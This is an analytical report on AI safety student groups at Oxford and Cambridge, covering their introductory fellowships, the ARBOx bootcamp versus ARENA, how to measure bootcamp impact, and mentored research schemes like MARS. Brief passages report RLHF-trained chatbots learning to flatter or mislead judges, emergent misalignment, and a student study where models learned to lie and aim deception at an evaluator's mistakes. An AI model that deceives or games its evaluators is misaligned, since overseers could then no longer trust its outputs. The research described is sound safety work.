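The two bootcamp participants are the most interesting result because the organisers recorded that neither had come across the field before. Within a few months both were on a technical programme in it, which is some evidence that the events made a difference. But they might have found the subject without the Hub, and nobody has reported whether they stayed in the field or how many others applied and failed.

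A group today could answer most of these questions by keeping one list of who attended what, with their consent, and sending them a short email a year later. OAISI and CAISH don't seem to have published comparable figures for their introductory courses, so anyone judging those courses has less evidence than readers had in 2022.

### Advertising as an AI group

The 2022 organisers believed that launching through OxAI had brought them a much larger technical audience than effective altruism publicity had. They also found it surprisingly easy to interest people in AI safety without appealing to effective altruism or to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

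The finding is plausible. A computer science student who sees a poster for a talk about deceptive language models can decide at once whether it sounds interesting. If the poster is about doing the most good, the same student first has to take an interest in moral philosophy, and perhaps hear about global health and animal welfare before anyone mentions AI.

However, the organisers gave no attendance figures for the earlier publicity, so there is no way to check how much larger the new audience was. They also changed the wording on the posters at the same time as they involved OxAI, which presumably already had members and a mailing list. These may have mattered more than the wording, and a new group at a university without an AI society would not have them.

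The organisers acknowledged that an audience of people "interested in AI" is self-selected, which reduced the diversity of thought among those who came, and said they were working on it. An audience from effective altruism would also be narrow, since its members tend to share an approach to ethics, so a committee has to choose between the two audiences or advertise in more than one way. AI enthusiasts are probably good at asking whether a safety technique works, but they may be slower than a historian or a trade unionist to ask whether a company should be building the system at all.

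The organisers later added a note saying they no longer endorse everything in the post, which weakens all of this further because they don't say which parts they have given up. When they wrote the post, they were already reconsidering their aim of getting more technical people into safety research. A committee that wanted to reach policy students might have judged the same publicity less favourably, because the audience was 69 per cent STEM.

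The results are also old, because the Hub held these events before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when the students interested in AI were mostly technical. Students in every subject now use language models, so a poster about AI probably attracts a broader crowd than it did then.

OAISI has kept the AI label and an urgent tone. Its 2025 home page opened by claiming that catastrophic risk from advanced AI "may be the defining issue of our time". CAISH headed the advert for its main introductory course "Transformative AI is coming. What will you do?" Lines like these attract people who already half agree, but they may put off a sceptical economist or lawyer, who would have to accept a forecast before reading the first week's material.

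### CAISH's Fast-Track

Fast-Track is the Cambridge group's six-week introduction to AI safety. The latest round with a listed date was in Lent term (January to March) 2025. CAISH's *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track* put the workload at three to five hours a week, or 18 to 30 hours in total, including workshops, reading, assignments and social events.

According to CAISH's application form, *AI Safety Fast Track*, the programme was open to Cambridge undergraduates and graduate students, and to professionals and other students from the Cambridge and London areas. Applicants uploaded a CV and chose a track. Experience of AI was optional, though it helped people applying to the technical track. The organisers had no rule against using a language model to write the answers, but warned that it was usually obvious and often made an application worse. The priority deadline was 14 February and the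 general deadline was 7 March, and the organisers made decisions as applications came in.

Participants began with one to three facilitated introductory workshops, which were the same for every track. CAISH called this stage "Context Loading", a joke about the material that a language model takes in before it answers. To continue, participants had to attend the workshops and complete assignments on them to the organisers' satisfaction. CAISH warned that some people would not get through, but it did not publish the standard for passing or the number who failed.

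Those who passed moved on to "Inference Time", named after the stage at which a trained model responds to new input. They chose from workshops and lectures by academics and professionals, and had to attend at least four to complete the programme. Some sessions involved programming in Python, and others dealt with policy. The tracks were fairly loose, because the organisers used participants' choice of track mainly to decide which workshops to put on in the second half.

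All the workshops were in person in Cambridge. CAISH provided dinner or snacks, and offered to consider paying travel costs for Londoners who could not otherwise come. Someone who applied on 7 March had less than four weeks of the month left for both stages, so late applicants presumably had to fit the six weeks into a shorter time or miss some of the options.

CAISH told applicants that alumni of its network worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and UK AISI, but it did not say that they had taken the Fast-Track course. Some may have been established researchers when they joined the network, so the list is a poor guide to what people do after the course.

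The CAISH entry in the students' union directory still includes Fast-Track, but no round after early 2025 seems to have left an application page.

### OAISI's two fellowships

OAISI's introductory courses took less time. Its *Strategy Fellowship*, a reading group in Michaelmas term (October to December) 2024, took two hours a week for six weeks. The organisers wanted both people already working on AI safety, who might want to see how their work depended on forecasts about AI, and students who knew only a little about the field.

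The following term, OAISI ran its AI Safety Fellowship, which provisionally replaced the strategy course. Groups of five to eight people spent the first three weeks on the overall case for concern about advanced AI. The next three weeks covered ways to reduce the risks, in separate technical and governance groups. This course also required participants to be accepted a second time, midway through, to continue. OAISI assigned participants to a track by background and interests, but did not say how it would decide who continued.

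Participants did all the reading during the sessions, from printed copies, which helped busy students because they had nothing to prepare beforehand. But the programme took only 12 hours in total, including the reading, so a participant probably covered less than someone who did three hours of work a week at Cambridge. OAISI paid its facilitators by the hour. The facilitators also arranged the meeting times, provided snacks and answered questions between sessions, so a participant's experience must have depended a good deal on which facilitator they got.

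| Programme | Latest dated round | Time | How people got in | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAISI Strategy Fellowship | Michaelmas 2024 | 12 hours over six weeks | Application | Provisionally replaced in early 2025 |
| OAISI AI Safety Fellowship | Early 2025 | 12 hours over six weeks | Application, then a second acceptance halfway | No later round found |
| CAISH Fast-Track | Early 2025 | 18 to 30 hours over six weeks | Application, then assignments | Still in the students' union directory in August |
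| CAISH membership | Undated | Regular meetings and a winter weekend | Application showing good knowledge of the field | No dated intake found |

For students who don't want to wait for either group, OAISI recommends BlueDot Impact's courses in its FAQ. Students can take them formally or study alone.

### Selective or open entry

Both groups have good reasons not to admit everyone to their courses. Each discussion of eight people needs a facilitator, and a small student group has a limited number of them. People who have done the reading also get more out of a discussion when the others have done it too. Guest researchers give up an evening to teach, and they are more likely to come back if the audience understood them.

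CAISH used two filters, a CV and assignments, and the assignments are probably fairer. A CV rewards students who found the field early or had an internship, whereas anyone who came to the workshops could do the assignments. The assignments also take the organisers more time, since somebody has to read them.

But beginners often don't know yet whether the subject interests them, and an application form with a CV is a lot to ask of someone who is merely curious. Selection can also narrow an already narrow audience, because organisers who believe the risks are urgent may unintentionally favour applicants who already sound convinced. And selection makes a course's effect harder to judge, because students who were good enough to get in might have done well without it.

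In 2024, OAISI told students who had missed a deadline to get in touch anyway, since there might still be space or another round soon.

Lectures avoid most of the difficulty, because an extra listener adds almost no work. In autumn 2025 Jason Brown and Lennie Wells organised 16 lectures in Cambridge on how language models work, what can go wrong when people build AI agents on them, and how to reduce the risks. The university's data science centre, C2D3, listed the series, *Language Models and Intelligent Agentic Systems*, as its own. The series was then in its second year. At Oxford, Fazl Barez taught a five-day course that October, *AI Safety and Alignment*, with lectures open to all Oxford students and separate labs with reserved places. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and an OAISI committee member was a teaching assistant. The lectures alone lasted 12 hours,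 as long as OAISI's whole introductory fellowship.

Barez's arrangement seems the best of these, since it keeps small groups for the work that needs them and opens the rest to everyone. A student group without a lecturer can do something similar by opening its talks and socials to all, selecting only for discussion groups, and sending the reading list to everyone it rejects. The rejected students would then mainly miss out on the company of other students, so inviting them to the next social would help too.

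### What policy students can do

Policy students can take part in both groups without writing code. OAISI tells them that its introductory programmes assume no technical knowledge. It says some familiarity with how developers train AI models is helpful, but that students can pick it up without formal study.

CAISH did not publish a full syllabus for Fast-Track's governance track, but its sample questions give some idea of the content. One was whether sanctions on the semiconductor industry would worsen or ease the race between major powers to develop AI. Either answer is defensible, since restrictions on chips might slow a rival down or might lead it to build its own chips and trust its competitors even less. Another question was how to prepare for AI systems that help with research and development.

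OAISI's strategy fellowship came closer to a complete policy course. Participants studied forecasts of when powerful AI might arrive, including the scaling hypothesis, the idea that models keep improving as developers give them more computing power and data. They then studied how AI might cause a catastrophe, the supply chain for chips and the plans of the main AI companies. One session included *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which OAISI grouped with the differences between the United States and China under "partisan approaches". The last topic was whether anyone could realistically slow AI development down.

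A politics or law student might notice that the list had no entry for legislation, courts, regulators or public opinion. These may have come up in discussion, but the course was mainly about strategy for people who already worry about AI. Someone who wanted to learn how a bill gets through Parliament, or how a regulator investigates a company, would have needed to look elsewhere.

OAISI also held a one-day symposium on communication, media and advocacy at Trajan House on Saturday 8 February 2025. The guests were Suzy Shepherd, who wrote and directed the film *Writing Doom*; the animator Elizabeth Cox; and Michel Justin, a journalist associated with Tarbell, which supports reporting on AI. OAISI wanted participants who were already engaged with AI safety and were either considering communication work or hoping to explain their own research better, so students with no background in AI would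 have done better to take the introductory course first.

Policy students could do research through a separate Oxford programme, Oxford GAP, which put them in teams of two to five to work on short governance projects for five to ten hours a week. It expected most of them to have their own small project instead of assisting a senior researcher. Applications are now closed. CAISH's MARS programme takes governance projects as well as technical ones.

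### The stream that OAISI withdrew

In 2026 OAISI's organisers proposed adding a "generalist" stream to that summer's ARBOx bootcamp, alongside the technical one, for people who did not want to become researchers. They wrote that non-research careers in AI safety were probably underrated.

Each day would have included a session led by a guest speaker or an organiser and a group activity in the afternoon. OAISI mentioned writing sprints, tabletop exercises (in which people act out a crisis) and small hackathons. The likely topics included explaining AI risk to the public, judging projects and grant applications, forecasting, and setting up new organisations. Participants would also have worked on a larger project of their own. Like the technical stream, this one was to be free, with lunch for everyone and accommodation for people from outside Oxford. Applicants needed judgement and general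 competence, but not technical knowledge.

The organisers warned from the start that the stream might not run, depending on how many people applied and how well they fitted, in which case successful applicants could defer their places to a later year. OAISI then added a note to the advert saying that it no longer planned to run the stream but might in future, and invited people to leave their details. It gave no reason, but it may have had too few suitable applicants or been short of staff or money.

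The withdrawn stream would have suited future managers and grant-makers better than future civil servants, because its list of topics left out law, regulation and international relations. But its withdrawal still matters to policy students, since OAISI's summer bootcamp was left with only its technical stream.

### Whether policy students get as much

Beyond the introductory stage, most of the regular activities have been technical. In spring 2025, OAISI was running a weekly dinner for technical researchers, a reading group on AI control (how to use a model safely even if it might be working against its users) and the Thursday project evenings in the computer science department. The reading group was already full. A policy student could have brought their own project on a Thursday, but would have worked among programmers.

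Paid work in Cambridge also favoured technical students. CAISH sought interest in *Cambridge AI Safety Research Assistantships (CASRA)*, a scheme that would pay fewer than ten Cambridge students to help AI safety professionals for eight hours a week over one term. The scheme was for students with strong technical backgrounds, ideally graduates of the ARENA engineering programme, even though some of the projects were to be in AI governance. In July 2025, CAISH advertised for a programme manager with "technical" in the job title, though the job included workshops for non-technical people.

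OAISI's leadership has moved the other way. Computer scientists were a majority on its spring 2025 list but only two of the five people on the later one. The others came from economics, philosophy, and PPE (philosophy, politics and economics). The new president, James Lester, researched economic incentives in AI governance. He wrote on the committee page that he was especially happy to talk to people from policy or less technical backgrounds. That should make it easier for such students to join, although committee members' degree subjects don't determine the group's programme, and the generalist stream was withdrawn in the same year.

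The imbalance exists partly because technical courses can borrow ARENA's exercises, and a student can see whether the code runs. Judging a policy memo takes an experienced reader, and few student committees include one.

Demand for people with policy skills seems real. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Call for Applications* (2026) said that social scientists were still largely absent from policy discussions about AI, and announced a training programme for 15 to 20 of them, with a conference in Oxford from 8 to 10 October. Two of the three tracks in the next ERA fellowship are in governance (Reuben, *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027*, 2026). For people who don't want to do research, GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* offers projects such as managing policy engagement or organising a series of events.

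Both groups give policy students a fair introduction, and full-time fellowships are available later on. In between, policy students have much less to do than technical students, who can join a bootcamp or a project evening. A group could fill part of that gap cheaply by responding to parliamentary committees and government departments, which regularly ask the public for written evidence. Half a dozen students could draft a response on AI over a few evenings and have a local academic read it before they send it in.

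## The two-week technical bootcamp at Oxford

ARBOx is OAISI's main programme for technical students who have finished an introductory course. Over ten working days, participants build small language models, examine how they work internally and finish with a short project of their own. OAISI ran the first round in January 2025 and two more before the one it scheduled for summer 2026. ARBOx is free, and people from outside Oxford can apply.

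### Getting a place

Applicants need basic linear algebra, some Python programming and some knowledge of AI safety. Linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, is relevant because a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which it processes mostly by multiplying matrices. An introductory course in AI safety is enough, according to OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford*. A second-year mathematics or computer science student could probably meet these requirements already, while a history student might need a few months of preparation.

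OAISI's preferences for applicants have changed a little. For the first round, a footnote in *Apply for ARBOx* encouraged strong applicants who were heading for governance work, because the organisers thought a basic understanding of models was useful in many safety jobs. For the second, OAISI (2025) thought postgraduates and working professionals would fit best, though it would also consider strong undergraduates. In 2026 it looked for people keen to do technical work. It also planned a separate generalist stream, but later withdrew it.

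In 2026 OAISI warned that many more applicants met the requirements than it could accept, but still advised people who were unsure to apply. It did not explain in its adverts how it chose among qualified applicants, or give the number of applicants or places.

### The working day

Each day starts with a lecture. Participants spend the afternoon pair programming, in which two people work through an exercise together, usually with one typing while the other checks the work and makes suggestions. Teaching assistants help pairs who get stuck. Researchers give short talks over lunch, and there are socials in the evenings.

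ARBOx takes its format from ARENA, the London bootcamp, where participants have given it mixed reviews. After ARENA's eighth round, in summer 2026, about ten of the 26 participants criticised the morning lectures, mostly for being rushed, while a similar number praised them. ARENA reported that pair programming divided opinion most, although many participants called it the most valuable part. ARBOx participants with less programming experience will probably be the slower partner at times.

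A former teaching assistant gave the timetable of the second ARBOx in the comments on the forum post *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*. The first week had one day on networks for recognising images, one on transformers (the design behind today's chatbots) and three on interpretability. The second had two days on reinforcement learning and three on a project.

### What participants build and learn

The first big exercise is to build GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards, with about 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model splits text into pieces called tokens and turns each one into a vector. It then passes the vectors through 12 layers to produce a probability for every possible next token. In each layer, a step called attention lets the model use information from earlier tokens when it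 processes a token.

Participants write these steps in code. They can check their work by loading the parameters that OpenAI published and seeing whether the model produces sensible text. At ARENA, which has the same exercise, one participant felt they had learned months' worth of material in a few hours. ARENA's participants rated their confidence in building a simpler, one-layer transformer at 6.6 out of 10 before the course and 9.2 after.

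Participants next study mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which computations inside a trained model produce its behaviour. Safety researchers care about this because a model could give acceptable answers for bad reasons, and someone checking only the answers might not notice. Participants start with a simple mechanism called an induction circuit. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and the word "Harry" comes up again, parts of the model retrieve what followed the earlier "Harry" and make "Potter" more likely.

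A harder exercise uses a Redwood Research paper on indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small usually continues with "Mary". The researchers found that some attention components detect the repeated name, others steer the model away from it, and others copy the remaining name into the answer. To test these claims, participants run the model on the sentence and on an altered version, then copy one component's activity from one run into the other. If the answer changes, the component probably matters for the task.

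OAISI told a prospective applicant in 2025 that about half the course covered mechanistic interpretability. ARENA gives the subject only one week out of five, and a participant in its eighth round questioned whether even that should be reduced because the field's priorities were shifting. ARBOx may be less useful to people who mainly want to test models for dangerous abilities.

The second week introduces reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Developers use a version of it, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to make chatbots helpful and polite. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one in each. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

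Developers usually add a penalty to stop the chatbot from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. In simplified form, training maximises *r* − *βd*, where *r* is the reward model's score, *d* measures the drift and *β* sets the size of the penalty. A chatbot trained to please human judges may learn to flatter or mislead them, which is a well-known weakness of the method. ARBOx introduces RLHF only briefly, so participants will probably understand the method without being ready to use it on a large model.

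Participants also replicate a paper or two, rebuilding a published experiment and checking whether they get the same result. OAISI's example for the first two rounds was the IOI paper. For 2026 it chose emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Replication is good practice for research because papers often leave out details that participants have to work out themselves.

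The bootcamp ends with a three-day project. That is too short to produce a significant new finding, but participants get some experience of choosing a question and something to show a future supervisor.

### CaMLAB and the older bootcamps

The syllabus originated at Redwood Research, which ran its Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in January and August 2022. Groups in Britain soon copied it. In *Apply for the ML Winter Camp in Cambridge, UK*, Barnard, Hardie and colleagues (2022) announced a camp for 2 to 10 January 2023, which they ran with CAISH. It was for people with little or no experience of machine learning, who would sleep at Emmanuel College and work in the Sidney Street office. The organisers offered experienced programmers £200 a day to help.

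That spring CAISH itself ran the next round, the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB), from 26 March to 8 April. OAISI credits CaMLAB for the ARBOx syllabus. Erlebach, who handled enquiries, planned to take 20 to 25 people and wrote that the January camp had attracted 125 applicants for 20 places. Participants had to do 12 to 24 hours of preparation.

CaMLAB spent its first week on foundations. Participants wrote a simple program for drawing three-dimensional scenes, built an image-recognition network, and programmed their own version of backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust each parameter in training. They started on language models in the second week, and the published timetable had no project. The second ARBOx reached transformers on its second day and set aside three days for projects. ARBOx participants therefore get closer to current research but have less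 time to learn the basics.

Oxford also had a bootcamp before ARBOx. Rio P, one of its organisers, advertised it as a two-week version of MLAB for just under ten people, from 23 September to 7 October, probably in 2023. ARENA wrote in a report on its second round that it had also drawn on MLAB, so ARBOx's two models have a common source.

| Programme | Dates | Applicants | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
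| Cambridge winter camp | 2–10 January 2023 | 125 | 20 |
| CaMLAB | 26 March–8 April 2023 | No figure | 20–25 planned |
| Oxford MLAB | 23 September–7 October, probably 2023 | No figure | Just under 10 planned |
| ARBOx | 6–17 January 2025 | No figure | No figure |
| ARBOx2 | 30 June–11 July 2025 | No figure | At least 19, from survey responses |
| ARBOx3 | Probably January 2026 | No figure | No figure |
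| ARBOx4 | Scheduled for 28 June–10 July 2026 | No figure | No figure |
| ARENA 8.0 | 25 May–26 June 2026 | 571 | 30 offers, 27 started |

The date for ARBOx3 is a guess based on a remark by OAISI's president that the course fits between New Year and the start of the Oxford term.

### ARBOx or ARENA

ARENA lasts five weeks, or four for people who skip the introductory one. Both courses are free. ARENA also covers all travel to London, visa costs, housing and meals, but offers no stipend (ARENA, 2026). OAISI provides lunch, housing for people who live outside Oxford, and possibly some help with travel. For most people, the time ARENA takes is a bigger obstacle than the expenses, since five weeks without pay is difficult for someone with a job.

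The dates matter even more to undergraduates. ARENA's eighth and ninth rounds both overlapped with Oxford's terms, whereas ARBOx runs in the vacations. Many students who would like to do ARENA can't until they graduate.

ARENA is also very hard to get into. Applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and have an interview. For the eighth round, ARENA reported 30 offers in its summary but wrote further down that it had selected 35 people, eight of whom could not come. The second figure may include people from a waiting list. About 5 or 6 per cent of the 571 applicants were accepted, compared with 16 per cent at the Cambridge camp of January 2023. Twelve of the 26 who finished had doctorates or were working towards them, and only six were at bachelor's level. ARBOx may be easier to get into, but outsiders cannot tell without OAISI's figures.

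The main subject missing from ARBOx is evaluations, which are tests of what a model can and will do. ARENA spends a week on them. The gap in ARBOx is fairly easy to fill. ARENA's participants guessed that learning the evaluations material on their own would have taken 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning. The exercises are online, and ARENA runs a discussion group for people studying them independently.

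### The argument over what bootcamps do

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, probably from early 2026, started a dispute about whether these courses teach people much or mainly identify those who were already good. The critic was a research manager at MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, and had attended ARENA and been a teaching assistant at both ARENA and ARBOx.

The critic complained that bootcamp exercises are small and have one right answer, which the participant can check automatically. Researchers have to decide what to test, how to set it up and whether a strange result means anything. The critic wanted ARENA to make its exercises an entry requirement and spend its four main weeks on four short research projects.

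The critic thought a place on ARENA served mainly to signal to other programmes that someone was able. Part of the evidence was that at least four people who had done ARBOx were on elite fellowships: one on Anthropic's, one at MATS and two at LASR Labs, a London research programme. The critic asked what ARENA's extra three weeks added if people could get that far after two, and also pointed out that many ARENA participants had done safety research before they arrived.

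James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA, thought the Oxford fellows showed nearly the opposite, and that a structured course had perhaps made them better applicants. The critic then conceded that "signalling" might be the wrong word, and argued instead that the four had a very good chance of winning their fellowships even without ARBOx, because bootcamps and fellowships select for the same qualities.

The revised argument, which is about selection, is stronger than the original. If ARBOx works as a signal, it helps participants because having it on their CV gets them a place they would otherwise have missed. The field gains less, since somebody else loses that place. If selection explains the results, ARBOx did not affect the fellowships, because the organisers chose people who were already going to succeed.

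Lester, OAISI's president, had worked on admissions and evaluation for the second and third rounds. He welcomed the idea of research sprints, but as a step after a bootcamp. He thought much of ARBOx's value came from giving people confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which they rarely get from studying alone. This might explain how a short course could have good results, since a five-week course probably doesn't give someone two and a half times as much confidence as a two-week one.

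He also reported that surveyed participants agreed, by an average of 9.15 out of 10, that ARBOx had helped them develop technical skills for AI safety. They agreed much less with statements about its value as a signal. He did not say which round these scores came from. People with more research experience seemed to find the course no less useful for their skills, though he warned that too many other factors were involved to conclude anything from that. Of the 19 people who answered the survey after the second round, 14 were happy with the course's length and the other five wanted it to be longer.

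The critic recommended ARBOx over ARENA because it gave people much of the value in 40 per cent of the time. Lester accepted that this was true for many participants, but thought that people with five weeks to spare would learn more at ARENA.

Another commenter, who had done both ARENA and MATS, partly agreed with each side. They said they most valued the confidence, friendships and contact with researchers they gained from ARENA, along with the validation of getting in. They also said that the exercises had not made them a much better researcher, and that AI coding agents could now handle many of the details the exercises teach. Participants in ARENA's eighth round seem to have agreed about coding agents, since working with such agents was among the topics they most often asked ARENA to add.

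### What the placements and surveys leave open

The counterfactual effect of a course is the difference between what happened to its participants and what would have happened to them without it. A list of successful alumni shows only what happened, and organisers have to estimate what would have happened otherwise because nobody can observe it.

Suppose 100 people apply to a hypothetical bootcamp with 20 places. A year later, eight of the 20 participants have fellowships, and so do eight of the 80 people who were turned down. The rates are 40 per cent and 10 per cent, so the bootcamp seems to have quadrupled participants' chances of getting a fellowship. But the organisers picked the strongest applicants, who would have done better anyway. The table gives two possibilities that fit these results.

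| Hypothetical bootcamp | Mostly selection | Mostly effect |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 20 |
| Won a fellowship | 8 | 8 |
| Would have won one anyway | 7 | 3 |
| Extra fellowships because of the bootcamp | 1 | 5 |

The organisers could truthfully advertise eight fellows in both cases. Outsiders know even less about ARBOx, because they know of at least four fellows but not the total number of participants.

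ARENA's latest results include an example of the same problem. Six of the 26 participants in its five-week course finished with confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but ARENA disclosed that all six had received their offers before the course began. Two others had entered hiring processes as a direct result of attending. ARENA called them "counterfactual placements", which was premature because neither had got the job yet.

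Surveys have a different weakness, which is that participants can truthfully give 10 out of 10 to the statement that a course helped them develop skills, even if they would have learned nearly as much from the free exercises at home. After the January 2023 camp, CAISH tried to address this by asking participants to compare the camp with what they would otherwise have done. It reported that 94 per cent found the camp more valuable, which was probably all but one of them, since the published percentages fit 17 respondents. But they could only guess how useful those nine days would otherwise have been, and they answered at the end of a camp they had enjoyed.

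About a quarter of respondents wanted more time at ARBOx, which lasts two weeks, and about a quarter wanted more at ARENA, which lasts five. People seem content with roughly the length they signed up for, so the answers about length don't help much either.

Selection probably explains a good part of ARBOx's placements, since OAISI has more qualified applicants than places and the fellowships select for similar people. It is also plausible that participants learn something, because most people who build a transformer with help will understand it better afterwards, and many would never have finished the exercises alone. It is uncertain whether this changes anyone's career.

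### A fairer test

OAISI could compare the people who only just got in with those who only just missed out. It would score all applicants before making offers, keep the scores, and contact both groups a year later. The five lowest-scoring people admitted and the five highest-scoring people rejected should be very similar, so a difference in what they do next is more likely to come from the course.

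The groups would be too small to give a clear result. Suppose OAISI did this for four rounds and had 20 people in each group, and 30 per cent of those admitted and 20 per cent of those rejected won fellowships. The standard margin of error on that ten-point difference would be about 27 points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to ten points would take about 140 people in each group, or 14 years at two rounds a year. OAISI would do better to pool its records with ARENA and similar courses.

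Drawing lots for the last few places would make the comparison cleaner still, because only luck would separate the two groups. Some applicants would dislike it, but if they are too close to rank, a lottery is no less fair than a committee's guess. The results would still apply only to borderline applicants, and the strongest might gain less from the bootcamp because they already have more options.

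Neither method can separate what people learn at the bootcamp from the value of having it on their CV. Hindmarch said that ARENA had looked at its own borderline applicants, in unpublished work, and found that attending made a difference. He said the value of ARENA's name on a CV might explain this. To test for skill, organisers could give both groups the same small research task a few months later and have someone mark it without knowing who attended. Task scores also carry more information than whether someone got a fellowship, so fewer people might be enough.

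Lester acknowledged that surveys at the end of a course can mislead, and said OAISI was carrying out a six-month follow-up. OAISI does not seem to have published the results. Its advert for the fourth round listed places alumni had gone, including Anthropic and Redwood Research, but gave no numbers. The follow-up could show whether participants' confidence lasted and how many were still working on AI safety. If OAISI also sent the questions to the people it narrowly rejected, which would take only a few more emails, it could begin to make a proper comparison.

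## Part-time research with a mentor

A student who has finished a bootcamp can analyse the internals of a small language model, but usually can't yet tell which research questions are promising. That takes help from someone experienced, and most people with the experience already have full-time jobs. Student groups at Oxford and Cambridge have therefore looked for ways to support a lot of student research with a few hours of a supervisor's time.

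### The Oxford Labs and their successors

OxAI's safety group ran research projects called Labs, which took about an hour a week of a supervisor's time in 2022. In a later year, students worked on them for about five hours a week over eight weeks. At those rates, a group of four would do 160 hours of work for eight hours of supervision. Supervisors probably spent longer than that, because it also takes time to find a question that students can answer in eight weeks and to read their draft at the end.

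Students took the introductory course before joining a project. Machine-learning students were keen to do research of any kind, and the organisers worried that without this filter they would mostly train people who wanted to make AI more capable. A preparatory course with papers and coding exercises might have worked just as well, and would have taught students more of what the project required.

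AI Safety Hub, the separate organisation under Julia Karbing, soon had a similar programme. Open Philanthropy gave the organisation $203,959 for starting costs and contractors, and later added £37,359 for its "Safety Labs", which would match students with mentors. By summer 2023 the programme was called AI Safety Hub Labs. It then became LASR Labs, which now runs full-time in London. *Apply to LASR Labs* describes LASR as "previously run as AI Safety Hub Labs".

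The link to the Oxford Labs is less certain. The schemes shared a name and much of their method, but the Oxford society seems to have kept its own Labs going after AI Safety Hub started. AI Safety Hub probably expanded on the Oxford idea without taking over the programme.

The 2023 round was larger and more formal than the Oxford Labs. According to *Five projects from AI Safety Hub Labs 2023* (2023), 22 participants worked in five teams for 12 weeks, either part-time or full-time. Each team had one supervisor and aimed to write a paper. The organisers could not afford to pay the participants.

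Francis Rhys Ward's team studied deception in language models. Ward and his colleagues had already written a formal definition of deception in AI systems, so his five students could spend their time on experiments. They trained models using rewards from an evaluator that made systematic mistakes, and found that the models learned to lie. Larger models learned to aim their lies at the cases the evaluator got wrong. Weekly meetings are probably best spent building on a supervisor's unfinished work like this, since the supervisor already knows the subject and has a reason to attend.

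OAISI has tried an approach that needs even less supervision. For its weekly project evenings, it began collecting a list of projects that researchers want done but don't have time for. A list like this gives students a question to work on, but it doesn't give them someone who would notice if they misunderstood it.

### How MARS works

CAISH scheduled the latest round of MARS, called MARS V, for July to October 2026, with mentors from organisations including Redwood Research, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the American think tank RAND.

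Mentors propose projects, and applicants compete to join them. MARS V would have room for roughly 40 to 80 people if all of its 20 or so projects went ahead, with two to four participants in each team.

Applicants had to submit a general application by 3 May, and CAISH moved strong candidates to a second stage as it read the forms. In the previous round, that stage could include an interview in the applicant's own time and separate applications to individual mentors, according to Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 4.0 Participant Application*. Each mentor application could take up to two hours, so applying to four mentors might take a full day. Mentors could then set further interviews or tests. In an earlier round, CAISH told mentors that they chose their own teams and could withdraw if they didn't find good collaborators, so an applicant's chances depend partly on who else wants the same project.

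Successful applicants first prepare for two to four weeks, according to Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *MARS V* (2026), an events listing. They presumably read earlier papers and set up the necessary software then, so that these tasks don't take up the in-person week. For MARS V, this in-person "sprint week" was either 13 to 19 July or 20 to 26 July.

The teams then work remotely for eight to ten weeks, with each person doing 8 to 15 hours a week or more. That range comes to 64 to 150 hours in total, which is less than four weeks of full-time work. Each team also has a research manager from CAISH who helps keep the project moving.

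Mentors spend much less time on a project than students do. For an earlier round, CAISH expected mentors to work about ten hours in the first week and then hold a meeting every week or two. If each meeting lasts an hour, the total is about 14 to 20 hours. A team of three students, each working ten hours a week for nine weeks, would do 270 hours of research. In summer 2025 CAISH offered mentors $30 an hour, which is probably too little to attract anyone who isn't already interested in the project.

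Participants get no wage. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2026) told students at Purdue University in Indiana that it would cover airfare, lodging, meals and visa costs for the sprint week. Each team also gets at least $2,000 for computing, and technical participants get a subscription to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, $2,000 would rent one fast chip for 800 hours, which is enough for many experiments on small models but not for training a large one.

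A student who could otherwise earn £12 an hour gives up about £770 to £1,800 in pay over the remote weeks. MARS is still easier to combine with a job or a degree than a full-time fellowship, but students who need to earn money all summer may struggle to fit in even the part-time hours.

### From MARS 2.0 to MARS V

| Round | Dates | In-person week | Help with participants' travel |
|---|---|---|---|
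| MARS 2.0 | 13 January–15 April 2025 | Cambridge | £100 |
| MARS 3.0 | 7 July–late September 2025 | Cambridge | Some support, no figure |
| MARS 4.0 | 1 December 2025–mid-February 2026 | Cambridge | No figure |
| MARS V | July–October 2026 | Oxford or Cambridge | Airfare and visa costs |

The programme has become much more international. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 2.0* describes a scheme mainly for people based in Britain, especially around Cambridge, Oxford and London. It accepted applicants from abroad if they could attend the first week and meet at times that suited Europe, but £100 would not have covered an American student's travel.

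By spring 2026 the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) was recruiting through American university departments. In *Summer research fellowship for computer science students*, its co-director Dollman (2026) invited applications from the University of Florida and signed off with "Go Gators!", the university's sports slogan. CAISH sent similar invitations to computer scientists at the University of South Carolina and economists at Columbia University. It mentioned different projects to different departments.

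A larger pool of applicants gives mentors more choice, and probably stronger teams, but it makes it harder for Cambridge students to get in.

At about the same time, MARS changed its name from Mentorship for Alignment Research Students, used in its second and third rounds, to Mentorship for Alignment Researchers, used by the fifth. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 3.0 Participant Application* referred to "promising aspiring researchers", while the form for the next round referred to "promising AI Safety researchers". The new name fits a programme that also takes working professionals, although it may discourage second-year students who don't yet think of themselves as researchers.

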